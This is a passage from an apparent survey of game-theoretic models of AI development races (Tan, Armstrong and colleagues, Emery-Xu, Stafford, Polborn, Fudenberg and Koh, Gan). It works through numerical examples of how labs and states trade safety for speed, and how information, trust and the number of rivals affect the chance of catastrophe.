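Tan's "suicide region" lies between the first and second thresholds, from 50 to 300 if ruin costs each country $1,000 billion and from 50 to 550 if it costs twice as much. There a country deploys although it expects to lose by it. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because D raises the second threshold and leaves the first where it is. (Tan's proposition about this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, and the printed condition for the region's existence does not follow from the equations. With S = 0, the region exists whenever there is any chance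 of ruin.)

A country cannot simply wait until V reaches 300, for the same reason the two newspapers bought their presses too early. If its rival planned to deploy at 300, the country would do better to deploy at 299, where it expects to lose $0.8 billion instead of $200 billion. The rival would then prefer to deploy at 298, and so on down to 50, where leading and following are equally bad.

### What the cancellation needs

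The danger in Tan's model falls as the countries spend more time on safety research. It cancels only because Tan compares a leader and a follower on the same date. Suppose a country expects that if it holds back, its rival will deploy a year later, when π has risen to 90 percent. If V is still $200 billion and D is $1,000 billion, the expected loss is $80 billion from deploying now and $100 billion from holding back, so the country deploys. If D is $2,000 billion, the expected losses are $280 billion and $200 billion, so it waits. The cancellation is exact only if the rival would deploy almost at once. Tan accepts part of this point, predicting that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind will go back to weighing the danger.

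Tan also assumes that a catastrophe costs a country the same whoever causes it. If it cost the leader more, for instance because the accident happened on its territory, the difference would restrain the leader. In the example with V at $200 billion, the leader's $120 billion advantage would disappear if catastrophe cost it $600 billion more than it cost the follower. Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case, because Tan models a first strike as one in which the country that waits stays safe. The whole of D then counts in the comparison, and the threshold rises from 50 to 300.

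A larger D can instead speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI is safer. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 80 percent and its rival's with only 70 percent, though they cannot both be right. Deploying first then seems to lower the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to the country if D, the loss from ruin, is $1,000 billion. That is more than the $40 billion that deployment costs, so the country would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". By the same algebra, a country that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to hold back.

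Tan writes that a country that loses the race could lose its sovereignty, but in the formula the follower's payoff is never below zero if the AGI is safe. Adding a loss L for the follower lowers the threshold for leading by L. In the example, a loss of $50 billion would lower the threshold from $50 billion to zero.

The argument that lowers the threshold from 300 also requires a moment when a country without a rival would deploy. Tan's model always has one if AGI is worth more than it costs to deploy, because safety research eventually makes the danger negligible. If research could not reduce the danger and V stayed below 300, each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Whether anyone deployed would then depend on the size of D. Tan reports that three RAND Corporation researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, similarly found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if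 the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they study the choice to enter a race, whereas the new model takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan's result is therefore narrower than the claim that catastrophic risk cannot deter a race.

Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would barely slow the competitors, because it would only raise their estimates of D. But it would probably also lower their estimates of π, and π does not cancel, because the leader collects V only if the AGI is safe. If both countries lowered π from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold for leading would double from 50 to 100. Tan also cites the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of disaster. Countries that thought the danger small would also have accelerated, so this does not show that the cancellation caused the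 acceleration.

Within the model, two changes would raise the threshold for leading from 50 to the joint optimum of 550. One is a liability of 2D, here $2,000 billion, that falls only on the country that deploys an unsafe AGI. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough money to cover global ruin and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. The other is to give the follower about 45 percent of the value. At 50 percent, no country would want to go first, however safe AGI became, because the follower would get the same share without paying the deployment cost. Doraszelski's firms are too slow for a similar reason when the loser can copy the product for free. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little when sharing too little risks ruin.

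### People outside the contest

Suppose the lake also has a fishing town that would lose $8 billion in a spill. The companies' spending doesn't change, because neither company's payoff includes the town's loss. With each company spending $12.5 million on speed, the chance of a spill is 2.5 percent and the town's expected loss is $200 million. Every $1 million that a company spends on speed raises the town's expected loss by $8 million, eight times as much as it raises the company's own.

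The town is still better off when a spill would hurt the companies too. If they moved their plants upstream, beyond the reach of a spill, each would spend $25 million on speed, raising the chance of a spill to 5 percent and the town's expected loss to $400 million. The threat of damage protects the town only because it leads the companies to spend less on speed, so pollution that occurs no matter who wins gives the town no such protection.

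An agreement between the companies may also help the town by accident. If the danger comes from haste, the companies gain by slowing down, and the town becomes safer. But if the danger comes from the pesticide itself and costs each company only $20 million, together they gain $60 million by making it, so they have no reason to agree to stop, however much it harms the town. Farmers who would buy the pesticide are also outside the contest, like the passenger in the taxi race, so the socially best speed may be higher or lower than the one the companies would agree on.

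In principle, the town could pay the companies to be careful, as the United States and Russia paid Ukraine to give up its missiles, but a company selling safety would have to threaten each household separately. Few people would believe the threat, because carrying it out when one household refused to pay would mean giving up the payments of all the others. Jehiel and colleagues point out that their seller's income depends on threats it may later not want to carry out. Their seller also considers only the three countries it can charge. If each of them would suffer $3 billion of harm instead of $8 billion, the seller would earn most by selling the weapon, even if the sale did $50 billion of harm to countries it had not invited.

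Tan's "social planner" threshold of 550 maximizes the combined payoffs of the two competitors and counts nobody else's. If ruin also cost the rest of the world $10,000 billion, and the rest of the world gained nothing from AGI, the threshold would be 3,050, and the liability needed to reach it would be $12,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion. The gap would be wider if the competitors were companies, because their own losses would be a smaller part of the total. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' payoffs, but they reach a different conclusion about whether danger restrains the rivals, because in their model the hazard rises with the most advanced firm's technology and each firm takes this into account when it decides whether to stop.

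## AI models in which speed is paid for with safety

The companies on the lake spent money to go faster, and the danger was a by-product. In most models of AI races, a lab goes faster by giving up safety, because engineers and computers that are making a system more capable cannot also be testing it.

Suppose n labs each have one unit of effort. A lab puts a share x into speed and the rest, 1 − x, into safety. Its chance of finishing first is its share of all the labs' speed, which is Tullock's rule with m = 1. Only the winner deploys its system, which works safely with probability 1 − x and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. If the other labs' speeds add up to S, the lab's expected payoff is

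x(1 − x) / (x + S).

The lab's best speed satisfies (1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x). In the symmetric equilibrium, S equals (n − 1)x, so the condition becomes n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

With two labs, each puts a third of its effort into speed, and the winner's system is safe 67 percent of the time. Safety falls to 60 percent with three labs and 56 percent with five, but it doesn't fall below 50 percent however many labs join. To check the two-lab case, suppose one lab puts a third of its effort into speed. If the other does the same, it has a 33.3 percent chance of a safe win. If it puts in 40 percent instead, its chance of finishing first rises to 54.5 percent, but its chance of a safe win falls to 32.7 percent.

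A lobbyist in a Tullock contest spends the money whether or not they win. Here, cutting corners hurts a lab only if it wins, because nobody uses the losing system. This formula, unlike Tullock's, therefore never predicts an expected loss. For two labs and any decisiveness m, each lab's haste x is m/(m + 2) and safety is 1 − x, so safety is 50 percent at m = 2 and 29 percent at m = 5.

The assumption that a disaster is no worse for a lab than losing is extreme. A less extreme version gives a lab 1 − g when a rival wins safely, and still 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call g *enmity*. It is the gap between winning and losing safely, as a fraction of what the winner would lose in a disaster. The same algebra gives x = (n − 1)g / (n + (n − 1)g). Enmity is one half when a lab's payoff from losing safely is halfway between its payoffs from a disaster and from winning.

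| Number of labs | Safety if g = 1 | Safety if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 56% | 71% |

The model leaves out discounting, consumers and bystanders. Speed therefore decides only who wins, and both the joint optimum and the social optimum are as close to complete safety as the labs can get. With discounting, the labs as a group would want some speed. Consumers who need the system soon would want more, and bystanders who would suffer in a disaster would want less.

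### When the best team is sure to win

Armstrong and his co-authors model a race decided by score instead of by lottery. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s. As μ grows, the outcome depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

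At full enmity (g = 1), this is a first-price auction, although the report does not mention auctions. A team's capability corresponds to how much a bidder values the object, and its score to the bid. The winner keeps the difference, s, and the losers pay nothing.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three assumptions about what teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ points. It also costs the team a point of safety in the one case in n in which it wins. The two balance when s = μ/(gn), up to a maximum of 1.
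- If each team knows only its own capability, it behaves like a bidder who shades its bid. With two teams and g = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 40 percent safety.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader has to stay just out of the second team's reach. At g = 1 its safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 allows 30 percent safety. At g = 0.5 the same lead allows 60 percent, because the second team gains less from overtaking.

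The table shows the chance of disaster at full enmity.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The second and third columns are equal at μ = 1 because a first-price auction has the same expected revenue whether or not the bidders know one another's valuations. They differ at μ = 2 because safety cannot exceed 100 percent. Once a leader is far enough ahead to reach that limit, a larger lead adds no safety, while narrow leads are as dangerous as before.

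The report's best-known conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous. The first column supports this, since teams are always safest when they know nothing. But whether secrecy between teams helps depends on enmity. With two teams, μ = 1 and g = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that public information can be safer than secrecy when enmity and μ are low.

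"Racing to the Precipice" also describes a case in which extra teams make disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

### Adding luck to the race

A lead matters less if the follower may still win by luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep Armstrong's capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but let chance help decide which of two states wins. They use the difference form of the contest success function, in which the odds depend on m times the gap between the states' scores. If two states are equally capable and one takes full precautions while the other takes none, the state without precautions wins 73 percent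 of the time at m = 1 and 99 percent at m = 5.

Higher decisiveness (m) usually means more danger. When enmity is full, μ is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both take every precaution at m = 1. The chance of disaster rises to 31 percent at m = 5 and 42 percent at m = 10, and it approaches Armstrong's 50 percent as m grows.

Rivals that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Cutting corners in a close race helps only if a small edge is likely to decide it, which is more likely when m is high. In the main example given by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is therefore safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The added danger may be small, though. At these values, Armstrong's formulas, which describe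 the limit of very high m, give a chance of disaster of about 49.5 percent under both public and private information. At any m, a race in which teams don't know their own capabilities is at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles without showing them, and the United States Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, a public demonstration showed that the rivals were close. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. The cases fit the model but show only how fast the rivals moved, not how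 careful they were. Khrushchev also meant his boasts to discourage the Americans, so the missile case is as much an example of a failed bluff as of secrecy.

Decisiveness is even harder to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what it takes to succeed. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the work was secret and spending was rising fast. But the war had also raised enmity by then, so it is unclear how much of the secrecy and spending came from greater decisiveness.

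In all these models only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count, as they would if both states were testing dangerous prototypes. If both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is full and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions counted. At μ = 1 and very high m, safety falls from 50 to 25 percent. Half the benefit of a state's care now goes to protecting a success that may belong to its rival, which is another form of Gan's hazard externality.

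### Leaders, laggards and the choice to wait

Teams in these models choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes a race in which waiting makes a technology safer because states come to understand it better. The changing lead in this model comes from multistage patent races, but players must also decide when a technology is ready to use.

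Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. More advanced versions are more likely to win. A version is most dangerous at the limit of a state's knowledge and safer one level below it. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without any danger.

Stafford and colleagues found that making the most dangerous version safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1, and each has a 25 percent chance of moving up each period. The table shows the effect of making the most dangerous version riskier. The last column follows from the model's rules.

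| Chance that a version at the limit causes a disaster | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy their most advanced version at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys an older version and the follower waits | 9% |
| 21% | Both wait, and use an older version if the follower catches up | 4% |

Lowering the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes disaster about four times as likely. This is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. The jumps are so large because the states have only a few versions to choose from. In Gan's model, where labs can adjust their speed by small amounts, the extra speed cancels only part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed. But the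 racing labs raise research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a closer race can be either safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win, the follower gambles, because it can compete only by deploying its best version, which is also the one it understands least. Catching up then makes a disaster less likely, because the follower understands that version better and can use it more safely. The online experiment described earlier offers only thin evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind.

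### Money, computing power and the critical number of firms

The models so far have a fixed number of rivals. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) treats the race as an all-pay contest that only the most competitive teams enter. In the same way, the lobbyist who valued the licence at $50 stayed out of the all-pay auction against Ann and Ben. Under the raffle rule, any third lobbyist who valued the licence at more than $37.50 would join, so a less decisive race attracts more competitors.

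According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams know one another's capabilities, and they recommend taxes on AI development and public procurement to encourage cooperation. In the worked model, the effect of a tax on the prize depends on how bad a disaster is for a lab. If a lab gets nothing from either losing or a disaster, a tax that takes half the prize halves every payoff and does not change the race. If a disaster is as bad for a lab as winning is good, the same tax raises safety from 75 to 82 percent with three labs, because it makes the prize smaller relative to the loss from a disaster.

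A government could also make computing power more expensive. In a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, labs divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that when the labs are alike, a higher price makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does. Suppose performance is proportional to computing power and safety work grows with its square root. If every lab's computing power is halved and they divide it as before, performance falls by 50 percent and safety work by only 29 percent, leaving more safety work per unit of performance. If safety work grew faster than performance, the higher price would make the race less safe.

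Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also let labs divide resources between speed and safety. In their model, speed brings AGI sooner as well as improving a firm's odds, which makes the model a descendant of the patent race. They found that when the number of firms is below a critical level, firms expect to gain from the race, and giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to end up worse off, for the same reason as the companies on the lake, and extra resources raise the risk.

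A simple extension of the worked model, not taken from the cited work, produces the same pattern. A lab reaches AGI at a rate equal to its speed x times its budget, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and every lab loses 1 in a disaster. The table shows the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster.

| Number of labs | Small budgets (0.1) | Budgets ten times as large (1) |
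|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

When budgets are small, AGI is a long way off, and a lab hurries mainly to bring it closer, whatever its rivals do. When budgets are large, AGI will come soon anyway, so a lab hurries mainly to take the prize from others, a motive that is weaker with two labs than with five. In this example the critical number of labs is three, at which each lab expects to gain exactly nothing. The budget has a small effect here, but the size of that effect in reality would depend on how safety work reduces the danger.

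Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain (quoted in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The paper finds that a cautious, publicly funded lab can improve welfare in some circumstances.

### Where the models disagree

The six models differ in how rivals win and in what they give up to do so.

| Model | Who wins | What rivals give up | Closest older model |
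|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score, for certain | Safety | First-price auction |
| Naudé and Dimitri | One team takes all | Money for research | All-pay auction |
| Stafford and colleagues | Whoever first deploys successfully | Time to understand the technology | Patent race in stages |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The higher score, with luck | Safety | Difference-form contest |
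| Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager | Better performance improves the odds | Safety, bought with the same budget | Contest with a choice of spending |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed improves the odds | Safety, from limited resources | Patent race |

The models differ most sharply on how the number of rivals affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita and his two co-authors found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the danger. A year earlier, one of those co-authors, Mattias Polborn, had found nearly the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), where two rivals are the worst case and further rivals make the race safer.

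In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the player stronger in a Tullock contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the least careful player, so a more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same level, even if they value winning differently, and the player who values winning most determines what that level can be.

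The table compares the chance of disaster in four models. Polborn's column assumes that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that m is 3. Armstrong's assumes full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, and Gan's uses an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for three labs. Only the direction of change within each column is informative.

| Number of labs | Worked model (g = 1) | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
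|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% | 75% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 80% | 81% | 4.5% |

Adding rivals makes labs hurry more in the worked model but less in Polborn's, because the two models differ in when a lab's haste hurts it. In both, the improvement in a lab's chance of winning from a little extra speed shrinks in proportion to (n − 1)/n² as the number of labs, n, grows. In the worked model, haste endangers a lab's payoff only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss from haste shrinks faster than the benefit and labs hurry more. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe that a lab causes hurts it just as much whoever was going to win, so the expected loss hardly shrinks and labs hurry less. Polborn's result holds if no player values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe. It also describes only the least dangerous equilibrium, since complete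 recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

Polborn also assumes a single threshold for all players, so an extra lab adds no danger in itself. If each lab's system instead had its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, five labs that each took the 4.5 percent risk in the table would together create a danger of more than 20 percent, and two labs at 6.7 percent would create one of 13 percent. Gan tried a similar variation, in which each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. Labs may then slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case from one to five labs. More developers are therefore more likely to help if the danger lies in a technology they all share than if each new system is a separate risk.

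The models also disagree about how information about rivals affects safety, because they treat a lead differently. In Armstrong's model, a rival that catches up only reduces the leader's margin, so learning that a race is close reduces safety if the best team always wins. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower that catches up has also learned how to use the technology more safely, so revealing that a rival is level may be less dangerous than revealing that it is slightly behind. The effects of monitoring would therefore depend on whether knowledge makes systems safer or only more powerful.

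In Armstrong's model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, precautions depend only on differences in capability, so a subsidy that raised everyone's capability equally would leave precautions unchanged. A subsidy that widened the differences would make the competitors more careful on average. In the other models, the effect of extra resources depends on whether safety work grows as fast as performance, or on whether the race has more than the critical number of firms. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race safer in one model and more dangerous in another.

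## AI models in which rivals can slow down or stop

In most AI race models so far, a lab decides once how much safety to give up and cannot react if a rival becomes more careful. A real developer can halt a training run, watch its competitors and start again. Three papers from 2026 analyze when rivals would slow down or stop, and how much slower they would go if they could agree.

### When to stop

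In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, but it keeps earning from the technology it has built. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both, at a hazard rate that depends only on the leading firm's technology.

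Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues developing as long as the percentage growth in profit from another step exceeds the hazard rate, the chance that the step causes a disaster. For example, if the firm's future profits are worth $1 billion today and another month of development would raise them all by 2 percent, the gain is $20 million. If that month also carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, so the firm continues. It stops when the technology has advanced so far that the monthly risk exceeds 2 percent. The discount rate doesn't affect the decision because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

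While both firms are still developing, each has a reason to go on as long as it would continue under the rule if its rival stopped today. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how long this can keep them developing. A firm's own progress raises the value of its product by 30 percent a year. It also wins customers from the rival, which adds 50 percent a year when the firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. The joint optimum and the chances of disaster in the table are calculated from the example's formulas.

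| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 1.0 | 22% |
| Shortest race in any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Longest race in any equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

Together, the firms gain nothing by taking customers from each other, so they would do best to stop when the hazard rate reaches 30 percent a year. But a firm that is level with its rival also counts the customers it could win, so it wants to continue until the rate reaches 80 percent. If one firm stopped after two years, the other would still continue until year 2.8 and take 69 percent of the market.

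After 3.5 years, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and decide that another step is no longer worth the danger, so neither firm goes further. The countries in Tan's model had no such assurance, because if one held back, the other would still deploy. The shortest race lasts as long as a firm would continue if its rival had made no progress. No equilibrium ends sooner, because a more advanced rival can only increase what the firm gains from further progress.

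Fudenberg and Koh examine an equilibrium in which both firms expect the same one to stop first. With these figures, both then carry on for the full 3.5 years. Fiercer competition for customers raises the upper limit, and a more dangerous technology lowers both limits. The range is narrow in another example, where better technology only lowers the firms' costs and the limits are 0.51 and 0.59 years. A larger market makes those firms stop sooner, because they already earn good margins and a further cost saving adds proportionally little.

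### Waiting for news

The results so far assume that a firm sees immediately when its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. In their example, the hazard rate is a constant 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The table shows the value of each outcome to a firm when news takes two years on average to arrive.

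| What happens | Value, in years of present profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm goes on until it hears of this | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival goes on until it hears of this | 3.2 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping first is worth more than racing forever if the rival responds when it learns of the stop. The longer the news takes to arrive, the smaller this advantage becomes. If the delay averages more than 15 years, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, although both firms would be far better off if they stopped. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 percent instead, the threshold is only 2.3 years.

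Even with faster news, firms that fail to stop together may wait for each other, because each would rather stop second than first. Fudenberg and Koh show that this waiting cannot last long when news is fast enough. A firm gains little from outlasting a rival that will soon find out, while every extra month of racing endangers both. On average, the race therefore passes its upper limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the delay in news.

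### Doubting the rival

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, which Fudenberg and Koh model by supposing that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never does. *Trust* is the probability that the rival is rational. A firm that stops first gets a payoff of 3.2 if the rival is rational and 0.7 if it is crazy, compared with 1.2 from racing. Stopping first is therefore better than racing once trust exceeds 17 percent.

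Stopping together on an agreed date takes less trust. Each side is tempted to break the agreement and continue until it learns that the rival has stopped. Breaking the agreement yields 5.5 instead of 10 against a rational rival, and 1.2 instead of 0.7 against a crazy one. Keeping it is better once trust exceeds 9 percent.

If each firm thinks the other is less than 9 percent likely to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together or race forever, but neither will stop first. Above 17 percent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and at 50 percent the chance that they do is at most 4 percent. The thresholds are this low because racing is worth so little in the example. A less dangerous technology would require more trust. A rival that sincerely thought the danger small would also behave like the crazy type, so disagreement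 about the danger could lower trust as much as suspicion does.

Faster news can make cooperation harder, because a firm then loses less by breaking an agreement. Suppose trust is 8.3 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still stop on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is more attractive than keeping the agreement, but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. When trust is under about 5 percent, even instant news doesn't help.

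These results also depend on the danger ending when both firms stop. If a finished technology remained dangerous, stopping would only prevent the danger from growing. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and each year of development adds 2 percentage points to a permanent yearly hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, a firm stops when another year would raise its profit by less than 10 percent. At 30 percent, it continues until the gain falls below 5 percent, because it has a shorter expected future to lose.

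### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A technology is dangerous only while it is ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed pace slower than a firm's top speed.

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half a firm's full speed, and a firm that gets ahead of it creates a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. Full-speed work raises a firm's own profit at 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 30 percent a year. The discount rate is 15 percent. If both firms keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow at 5 percent a year without danger, which is worth ten years of present profit to each. If both race, profits grow at 10 percent a year, but the hazard cancels that growth, so racing is worth only 6.7 years of present profit to each.

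Racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger then depends on the rival's speed. A firm in the lead can remove the danger until the rival catches up, but by slowing to half speed it gives up 20 percent a year in profit growth, twice the hazard it avoids. Keeping pace is also an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to do the same.

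The outcome depends on the hazard rate. Below 5 percent a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than safety, so they cannot sustain a slower pace. Between 5 and 20 percent, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. Above 20 percent, a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent. Faster safety research therefore favours restraint here, whereas safer technology made the states in Stafford and colleagues' model more reckless.

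Waiting also requires the firms to start close enough to safety. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, once they are more than about 1.6 years of full-speed work ahead of safety knowledge, they would have to wait over three years for it to catch up. They would rather race, even if each knew that the other was willing to wait.

Labs also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a sprint right away. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, and that it races once it discovers cheating. With the figures above, keeping pace can last if the lag is under 3.3 years. If the hazard rate were 6 percent instead of 10, the lag would have to be under eight months, because a secret lead would be less dangerous to build. If the rate were above 20 percent, keeping pace could last however long the lag.

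Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside a lab, such as staff of METR, which tests AI systems. Quicker information always helps in this model, though the model assumes that firms never doubt each other's rationality. It also fixes the pace of safety progress, so it leaves out the choice between speed and safety work that is central to most other AI race models.

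### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between racing and an agreed pace. The model follows three equal labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers all later danger, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, although it also spends longer there.

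Racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would spend only 0.06 percent on capability and take 69 months to finish, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

The difference comes from how a lab weighs one more month of delay. Discounting lowers the value of its prospects by 0.25 percent, and the fall in its chance of winning the prize, from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, lowers it by another 2.5 percent. Delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but all three labs share that benefit equally. A lab therefore accepts the delay only if the total benefit is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, of what one lab expects to win. Under a common rule, the labs' odds don't change and the whole benefit counts, so 0.25 percent is enough.

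Gan calculates what happens when the contest for the prize, the hazard externality or both are absent. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| What drives the labs besides discounting | Benefit that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
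| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the race due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Ending the contest while the externality remains lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already took all of the danger into account, ending the contest would lower the chance from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

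The contest and the externality multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the weight a lab gives to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning. Removing either force first therefore also removes the part of the gap that exists only when both are present. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. The average is then 44 percent, so the externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

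The 69 months are optimal for the labs jointly, not for society. A rule that delayed the labs by no more than a year would achieve much less, leaving a 47 percent chance of catastrophe after 30 months.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and describes as judgements. There are also no data on how much a head start improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership. Gan set the strength of this effect at the value that makes three racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability. At that value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model's result of 69 months depends on these choices.

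For a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength produces an equilibrium in which labs devote half of their computing power to capability. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a lab that slows down faces more danger in each extra month. At nine months, a lab whose rivals devoted half would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to devote as much as possible. This matters because the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the contest strength at its original value, labs in a nine-month takeoff devote 95 percent to capability and finish in seven months.

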